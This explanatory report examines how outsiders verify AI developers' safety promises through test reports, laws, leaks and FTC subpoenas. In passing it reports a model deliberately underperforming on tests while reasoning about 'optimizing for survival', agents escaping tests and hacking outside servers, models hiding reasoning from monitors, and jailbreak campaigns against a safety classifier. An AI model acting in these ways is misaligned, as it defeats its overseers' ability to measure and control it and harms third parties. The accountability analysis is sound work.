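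### Higher scores without different practices

The 2023 and 2024 editions are easier to compare because they used the same 100 indicators. The average score rose from 37 to 58 in about seven months. The researchers relied on public information in 2023 but asked companies to submit reports in 2024, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for roughly half of their points.

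Publishing much of this information could raise a company's score without any change in what the company did. For example, several companies clarified that they used no human labor to create training data, and others revealed how much computing power they had used to train their models. A company can publish such facts years after it made the relevant decisions.

The 16.6 indicators are also some of the best available evidence about what it means when a company publishes nothing on a topic. On roughly one question in six, the average company had relevant information that it was willing to publish but did not until the researchers asked. An outsider who assumed that the company lacked the practices it had not described would often have been wrong. However, the companies that agreed to submit reports were probably more open than the rest, so the figure may not apply to those that refused.

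A similar change happened within the 2025 edition. After seeing their initial scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. Most of the discussions between the companies and the researchers took place in August and September 2025 and concerned models that the companies had already trained. Most of the increase came from what the companies told the researchers, though a few points came from the researchers applying their criteria more consistently.

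Scoring may still change practice over time. Wan and colleagues report that companies developed internal processes for preparing these reports. Employees who have to describe a safety test may discover that nobody is running it. The index cannot show how often scoring leads to new practices, because a score rises by the same amount whether a company starts a new practice or describes an old one.

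### The Brennan Center's requests

When a company publishes nothing about a practice, outsiders can also ask it directly. *MIT Technology Review* did this on the first anniversary of the White House commitments, and all seven original signatories except Inflection replied. In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, emailed companies that had signed the White House commitments, a separate accord on AI in elections, or both, and asked them to describe what they had done. The center encouraged them to address each numbered commitment and set a deadline of January 16, 2025.

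Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Arm and ElevenLabs were among those that replied. Arm and ElevenLabs received questions only about the election accord. ElevenLabs answered the same day with a short message referring the center to an update the company had already published. Amazon (2025) replied 12 days after the deadline, after explaining that unexpected staff absences had delayed it. If the center had stopped accepting replies on January 16, it would have recorded that Amazon had not replied, even though the reason for the delay was unrelated to AI safety.

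The replies from Amazon and Google did contain facts that outsiders could check. Amazon named an international certification for its AI services and described invisible watermarks in the images and videos its models produce. Google addressed the White House commitments one by one. It cited a $10 million fund for safety research that it had created with partners, and gave the launch date and founding members of a coalition on AI security.

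Most of these facts concerned products, memberships and funding. The companies were much less specific about their internal safety work. Google wrote that it conducts "ongoing red teaming" of its frontier models on misuse, societal risks and national security, but gave no dates, testers or results. Amazon mentioned "extensive in-house testing" and work with other companies on methods for testing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not name those companies. A reader could confirm almost every checkable statement in the two replies without learning whether either company had tested a particular model well.

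Asking companies directly about weight security added little. Google wrote that it develops, trains and stores its models on infrastructure where it "can apply" its security framework, with support from central security teams. It did not explain who had access to the weights or how it detected threats from insiders. Amazon described how it protects customers' data, not its model weights. Both companies may have strong protections, but their answers did not include the details that Wang and colleagues had looked for.

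The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated companies on their commitments under the election accord. Its appendix explains that the center accepted companies' written claims without verifying them. The best rating was labeled "Commitment met per self-report". The lowest rating covered both commitments that companies had not met and those on which they had provided no information. Of these lowest ratings, 65.5% came from missing reports and the other 34.5% from reports that skipped a commitment. The Brennan Center recommended that future accords set standards for evidence and fund independent audits.

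The center gave Google two different ratings for the same promise to educate the public about AI in elections. In a progress update for the accord, Google mentioned its support for media literacy only in general terms, and the center rated the promise as partly met. In a letter to Senator Mark Warner, who had also asked signatories about their progress, Google cited election information panels, €25 million for media literacy and support for a fact-checking fund. The center rated the promise as met based on that letter.

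## Safety frameworks and test reports checked against releases and retests

Some promises are specific enough for outsiders to check without the company's help. If a developer promises a safety report with each new model, anyone can compare the report's date with the release date. Because developers revise these documents, the checker needs the version that applied on that day. The checker also has to decide what event triggered the duty to publish, which was the subject of most of the argument in the two best-known cases.

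Outsiders can also check a developer's test results, by repeating a test or running a similar one and comparing the scores.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5

Before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had promised several times to publish safety information. Under a G7 code, it had agreed to "publicly report" its advanced systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it made similar promises and added that it would be open about its risk assessments and their outcomes, according to Fortune (2025).

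On March 25, 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free but published no model card. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, gives a timeline of what followed. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no card because Google considered the model an "experimental" release. Google published a six-page card on April 16, 22 days after the model became available, but the card did not mention outside testing. On April 28, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them.

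In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter that called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul promises, as Fortune (2025) reported. Google had already told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate". It now told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by the UK government's AI Security Institute and others. But it also said it had shared the model with the institute only after the March 25 release. The statement about the checks was therefore true, but many readers would have taken it to mean that the institute had tested the model before its release.

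No authority ruled on the dispute, because the pledges were voluntary and nobody could enforce them. The critics have the better argument about the purpose of the pledges, since a free public product can cause the same harm whether or not its maker calls it experimental. Google has the stronger case on their wording, because the published accounts of the pledges mention no deadline and the lawmakers themselves asked Google to set one for future reports. The dates show that Google published late, but they cannot show whether it tested the model before release, as it said it had.

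A similar dispute followed in February 2026. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run more. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects, based on the timing, that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. She was writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has made many of these accusations.

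### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The accusation against OpenAI concerns one line in the April 15, 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI labels models High or Critical when they reach its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For a model with High capability in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment (behavior that the developer did not intend) "for large-scale internal deployment", which in effect means when many of OpenAI's own staff or systems use the model.

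OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated February 5, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. The card described many safeguards against misuse by customers. For internal use, it described monitoring that reviewed the model's activity only afterward, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

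OpenAI also said it thought the stronger safeguards were unnecessary because it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, a California law that has required large developers to follow their frameworks since January 2026. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance, Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The company said that the model had completed its full testing process and that its internal experts had confirmed the model did not show long-range autonomy in proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did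 not look ambiguous to him.

The text mostly supports Calvin. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI's defense has some basis, though. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability but added "probably". The summary came ten months before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, so its writer had no reason to take a side.

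To apply its interpretation, OpenAI also has to know whether the model has long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no robust test for this. The evidence in its system card is mixed. OpenAI described signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government tester saw the model still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multistage attacks.

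OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that capability out, but it did not require the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. If it had applied the same cautious standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own interpretation.

This looks more like OpenAI interpreting a vague rule in its own favor than concealing a violation, since the company disclosed both the weak monitoring and its interpretation. The promise concerned large-scale internal use, which may have begun weeks before the release, so the release date is not quite the right date to check. Outsiders don't know when that use began.

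In February, California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there was still no public ruling on the accusation by early December 2026.

### What the laws require

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The developer chooses most of the rules but must then follow them. It must also publish a report on each new model with the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says a system card that includes this information is enough. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

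Developers must send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Several companies skipped the AI Safety Index's questions on this subject. The filings must cover it, but the public does not automatically see them.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company follows its framework. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes an exception for statements that are "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". A company that sincerely and reasonably misread its framework might therefore not violate this ban, but it could still have violated the separate duty to follow the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

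New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Polk, it will require large frontier developers to implement, publish and follow frameworks, and to report safety incidents. The state's financial regulator will write detailed rules and help enforce the law, and the attorney general can sue over false statements. Accounts of the maximum penalty differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while the firm's alert on the March 2026 amendments, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, gives $1 million per violation.

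Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also agree to write a safety framework and follow it. METR (2025) published a sample framework that draws on the code. It covers risks from models that a company develops, sells or uses only internally, and has sections on keeping records, publishing documents and deciding when to reassess the framework. Signing the code is voluntary, and penalties come from the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including when a company gives regulators misleading information.

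Enforcement of these duties had barely begun by late 2026. In the most prominent case, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 after some of its models attacked another company's systems during testing. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading and that it failed to follow its own policies. Barmann reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) that OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

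The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. According to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the attack. That may be why the complaint cites the older laws. The suit could still produce the first ruling on whether a frontier developer's statements about its safety practices were misleading.

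The Midas Project made another accusation in September 2026 that is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. It promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to give the model a tier from one to three for each risk. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that none of the three system cards gives these tiers.

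OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. But that framework has no loss-of-control category, so those assessments could not have filled that gap. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the system cards, and a regulator could ask for the internal assessments.

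### Rewriting the promise

A developer that cannot meet its safety framework can change its conduct or change the framework. Suppose a company has promised to pause development if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. If the company deletes that promise a month before this happens, it can continue development and still truthfully report that it follows its framework.

Anthropic made a change of this kind in February 2026, when it dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet the required safety standards from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic announced the change, so it did not secretly break the old promise. But a reader who learns only that Anthropic complied with its policy in both 2025 and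 2026 would not know that the policy had become weaker.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said one reason for changing it was that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under a strict pledge, a company can lose months of work because of an alarming test result, so the people interpreting the result have a strong reason to find it less alarming. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But if he is right about the pressure, a weaker pledge could make a company's test reports more honest while making its safety practice worse.

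SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking commitments the law did not require. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher writes that the framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and that Anthropic's more detailed policy remains voluntary. She expects an auditor would find Anthropic in compliance with the framework because it requires so little.

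OpenAI's pause pledge is harder to assess. In the April 2025 framework, it promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In July 2026, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to meet the Critical definition for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the threshold and that it had paused "some internal work" until it could put stronger security controls in place, according to Fortune (2026). It released the model in September. Pausing some work falls short of halting development, but the pledge did not require a halt if OpenAI had already specified the safeguards, and outsiders cannot see when it did so.

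A company can also make an exception to its framework without changing the text. In August 2025, xAI set an unusually precise limit, saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with a model that acts on its own than with a chatbot. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just within the limit. The limit may have influenced xAI's work, but a slightly different test could have put the model over it.

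Keeping dated copies of each framework is the best protection against quiet revisions. A checker can then compare a release with the version in force that day and the one before it. The Midas Project tracks such changes publicly, but someone still has to judge whether a new version is weaker or just clearer. OpenAI said it would state more explicitly in future versions what it means about long-range autonomy. If it does, later models will comply with a rule that many readers of the 2025 text thought was stricter.

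### Why an accurate test score can mislead

Companies often use test results to argue that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why the results indicated safety when the models' scores often looked high. Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies did too little to bring out what the models could do, and shared too little information for outsiders to judge how much this had lowered the scores.

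OpenAI's o3 model illustrates the first objection. On three of four biology tests, it matched or substantially outperformed human experts, but OpenAI concluded that it was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI did not say what result would have led it to a different conclusion. Repeating the tests would not settle the dispute, which is about what the scores mean. A retest is more useful for addressing the second objection.

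The number of attempts is a simple example of how elicitation can change a score. If a model has probability *p* of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an attack has a 10% chance of working on each attempt, a tester who tries it once will usually see it fail, but one who tries it 16 times has an 81% chance of seeing it work at least once. Both can report their results accurately. The second figure is a better guide to the danger if attackers can keep trying.

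How testers score refusals can matter as much. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the questions in a biology test and answers 80% of the others correctly. It scores 56% if testers count refusals as wrong, 80% if they leave them out, and 86% if they count them as correct. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that GPT-5.2-thinking refused or partly withheld 30% of its answers on one biology test, which explained an apparent dip in its score. OpenAI counts such responses as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible, because someone who gets around the refusals may obtain the answers.

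A model may also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Giving a model more attempts would not necessarily correct a score that is low for this reason.

### Outside tests of GPT-5.3-Codex

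Readers can also use the system card to compare some of OpenAI's results with those of outsiders. OpenAI paid particular attention to the Safety Reasoner, which monitors for and blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests and answers. In one campaign, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a system to produce forbidden material across many requests. They found six complete ones, or about one every 229 hours. OpenAI concluded from this and a second campaign that bypassing the system took "a high level of effort".

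The UK's AI Security Institute took about 10 hours to find a universal jailbreak, which succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests with up to 200 attempts at each. This casts doubt on OpenAI's conclusion, at least for skilled attackers, but the two results are not directly comparable. OpenAI's testers worked with earlier models and had to find a method that worked consistently on six examples, while the institute could keep retrying. By the formula above, the institute's average success rate on a single attempt could have been as low as 0.75%. OpenAI observed that more skilled groups found jailbreaks faster. It also published the institute's result, even though it was unflattering.

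Irregular, a security company, tested the model's ability to carry out attacks and ran the same challenges on two older models.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2-thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

In the table, GPT-5.2-thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category, although OpenAI called the newer model its most capable for cybersecurity. The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes on its commands, may explain this. Irregular used OpenAI's coding tool for GPT-5.3-Codex but its own harness for GPT-5.2-thinking, so the table doesn't show how much the model and the harness each contributed to the results. A fair comparison would use the same harness for both models, or the best available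 one for each, with the same number of attempts and the same limits on time and computing power.

OpenAI's own comparison counts missing results as failures. In its Cyber Range test, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of 15 simulated attacks and GPT-5.2-thinking passed 47%, but the results table has no result for the older model on four of the 15. On the 11 attacks with results for both models, the pass rates are 91% and 64%. The newer model is still clearly ahead, but by 27 percentage points instead of 33. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts, so the test is better at showing whether a model can complete an attack than how reliably it does so.

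Outsiders could not repeat most of these tests exactly. OpenAI developed the Cyber Range internally, and one of its biology tests has never been public. Keeping that test private keeps its answers out of models' training data but also prevents independent checks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' reports on chemical and biological tests with a proposed reporting standard and recommends more transparency where reporting is still limited.

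Even though CVE-Bench, a test of whether models can exploit known kinds of flaws in web applications, is public, an outsider would need more than its name to repeat OpenAI's test. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems, withheld the applications' source code from the models and averaged three attempts at each challenge. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%, a difference of about one challenge. Had OpenAI run all 40, the newer model could have scored anywhere from about 77% to 92%, so an outsider's result of 80% on the full test would not show that OpenAI's figure was wrong.

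## Leaked, subpoenaed and whistleblower evidence

Outsiders can compare a release date with a promise or rerun a public test, but they can't see a company's employment contracts, computing budgets or internal rules. They learn about these when somebody leaks a document, an employee speaks out, or a court or government agency demands records. A document the company accepts as genuine can settle what its rules were. An account from an unnamed employee is weaker evidence, because readers can't judge the employee's motives or how much they could have known.

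| Case | Main internal evidence | Company's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Contracts and letters | Acknowledged the terms and withdrew them |
| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2023–2024 | About six unnamed people and one former team leader | Restated the pledge in broader terms |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | A rulebook of more than 200 pages | Confirmed it was genuine and removed passages |
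| OpenAI's dismissed researchers, 2026 | The researchers' own letter | Disputed their account |
| Staff doubts at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | More than two dozen mostly unnamed sources | Did not deny the doubts |

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported that departing OpenAI staff had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, or even mention the agreement, or risk losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI responded by telling the news site Vox that it had never canceled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when they left. The next day, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that a provision about canceling equity should never have been in the company's exit documents, and that he had not known about it.

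Piper then published some of the paperwork in *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024). Under one termination document, a departing employee had to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity. Other documents, signed by Altman and dated April 2023, gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity or to stop people from selling it.

OpenAI apologized, dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from them. Altman later confirmed that the old provisions had allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity, but said it had never done so.

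The documents contradict OpenAI's assurance that refusing to sign carried no risk, at least as a description of the terms employees had received, but they are consistent with its claim that it had never canceled anyone's equity. Altman's signature casts doubt on his claim of ignorance but does not disprove it, since executives sign long documents that lawyers have prepared.

The threat could keep former employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to give up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Most people would find that hard, so before May 2024 former employees' public silence was very weak evidence that they had no safety concerns.

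### The computing pledge to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. This was a more concrete promise than most, because computing power is expensive and product teams compete with safety researchers for it.

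No one has published records of how much computing power the team received. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team had never come close to 20%. Leike's statement supports the claim of a shortage, but the comparison with 20% comes only from the unnamed sources.

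Even if they were right, the pledge's wording makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI was behind schedule. OpenAI disbanded the team after about 10 of the 48 months. At an even pace, it would by then have owed the team

20% × 10/48 ≈ 4%

of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of it in later years. A team that had received far less than 20% by May 2024 could therefore have been on schedule. The refused requests are better evidence that OpenAI gave the work low priority, and disbanding the team made it harder to believe that the rest would follow.

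Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. In August 2024, after US senators had asked about the pledge, he wrote that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". But the 2023 pledge was for controlling superintelligent AI, and company-wide safety efforts could include filters for ordinary chatbot products, so OpenAI might meet the second version without meeting the first. Readers can find this discrepancy, the best documented in the case, just by comparing the two public statements.

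### Meta's rules for chatbot conduct

In April 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's testing "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical" and estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over 30 days.

That August, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described Meta's internal standards for chatbot behavior, which he had obtained. According to the document, which was more than 200 pages long, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. They allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations but prohibited it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

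Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said they were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited content that sexualized children. Stone also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently.

Meta's written standards treated some of these conversations as acceptable, which refutes any suggestion that they happened only when testers manipulated the chatbots. The document also weakens Stone's explanation, because a single employee can add a bad example by mistake, but several departments had approved these standards. It doesn't show how often the chatbots had such conversations, so the 0.02% figure could be correct, although even a small percentage of a very large number of responses could affect many children.

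In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico's attorney general had obtained in a lawsuit. The messages showed that child-safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots in early 2024. In other messages, employees wrote that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected parental controls. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and said the documents showed that Zuckerberg had directed that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. The messages are good evidence that staff raised objections but weaker evidence of Zuckerberg's reasons, because some contain only what employees had heard about his decisions.

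### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

The records of the most prominent dispute of late 2026 are still private. Around October 1, OpenAI fired three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

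*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that three safety researchers fired by OpenAI had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI's public statement was less specific, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

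The researchers gave their account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies at the time, while the company was still developing rules for the unprecedented investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them and checked with his managers. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The researchers wrote that she had asked the IT department to remove that access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

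Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her over the email access. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

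By mid-October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* was describing a different suspicion, that the three had leaked model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, identified the person in the chats as Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set their messages to disappear. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

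The link to METR therefore depends mainly on Korbak's account of a conversation, and neither side has published documents that would settle the dispute, though some probably exist. Wang's request to the IT department should have left a record, and Balesni's managers could confirm what he told them. The text of OpenAI's policies on the relevant dates would show whether the rules were as "clear" as the company says. The Signal messages would be the most direct evidence of what the researchers shared with Greenblatt, but they may have been deleted automatically.

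Both sides have reasons to give slanted accounts. The researchers need to protect their reputations, and OpenAI may have to defend the dismissals in court. Knowing why the researchers were dismissed would also reveal less about OpenAI's safety practices than the publicity suggests, because researchers who broke a rule about confidential information could still be right that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

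Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may affect how much insiders disclose in future. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak. If so, OpenAI's staff would probably have reported fewer problems in a November survey than in a September one, even if nothing else had changed.

Members of Congress have also used insider accounts to check what OpenAI told them. Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on October 29 about the dismissals. They cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that slowing the tests down would put the release schedule at risk. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter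 from Casar on August 31.

If the *Times* report is accurate, OpenAI's August letter left out something Congress would have wanted to know. That does not make the letter false, and whether the omission was misleading depends on what Casar had asked. The example shows a weakness of written answers to outsiders, who can check the statements a company makes but usually can't tell what it has left out.

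### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article, Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or given a false "cover story" to the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed, and some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

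An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic also said it had delayed training a recent model to allow more time for security. Neither spokesperson denied that employees had these doubts.

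Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, and one disgruntled employee is unlikely to have made it up. But it is too few to establish what "many" means. If two companies had 5,000 employees between them, 25 sources would be at most 0.5% of the staff. The sources could have described their colleagues' views accurately, but employees tend to talk most with those who share their concerns. Korbak and colleagues mention a firmer number, the 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. At least that many were willing to support its text, though they could have signed it without believing that a particular model is unsafe to release.

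The Axios report is also weak evidence that the companies' public statements were misleading, because their leaders had been voicing similar worries in public. Mills quotes a September post in which Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". The report's specific claims about how models behaved in tests are more useful than its description of the general mood, because test logs could confirm or refute them, and outsiders could compare those logs with the companies' system cards.

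### What compulsion adds

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand such records. It opened an investigation in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI escaped tests and attacked outside systems. It publicly confirmed the investigation on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

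On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. An agency spokesperson confirmed this in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. According to a single unnamed source in Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguarding practices and privacy policies. Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

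Unlike a leaker, who can choose which documents to reveal, a company that receives an FTC demand must hand over everything in the requested categories and certify under oath that it has done so, unless it persuades the agency or a court to narrow the request. The FTC should therefore receive routine documents as well as alarming ones, including records of safeguards that worked. It can also question executives under oath about gaps in the files.

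The request for marketing materials matters because the FTC has to compare what the company was telling customers with what incident records can show about what happened and when the company knew. Under the FTC's longstanding policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive, so an honest mistake could still break the law.

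The agency also planned to send demands to outside AI organizations, and *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) had already named METR as a subject of the investigation. Investigators could then compare what a company told its evaluator with the company's own files. This could make reports more accurate, but evaluators might also become more cautious about what they write down, or companies about what they share with evaluators.

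The FTC generally keeps the material it compels companies to produce confidential during an investigation, and may close a case without publishing the documents. Companies can withhold legally privileged material, and they have no records to produce for tests they never ran. The FTC also chooses whom to investigate, and Curi describes this investigation as one of several steps by the Trump administration to show that it is being firm with AI companies. By early December 2026, the FTC had announced no findings.

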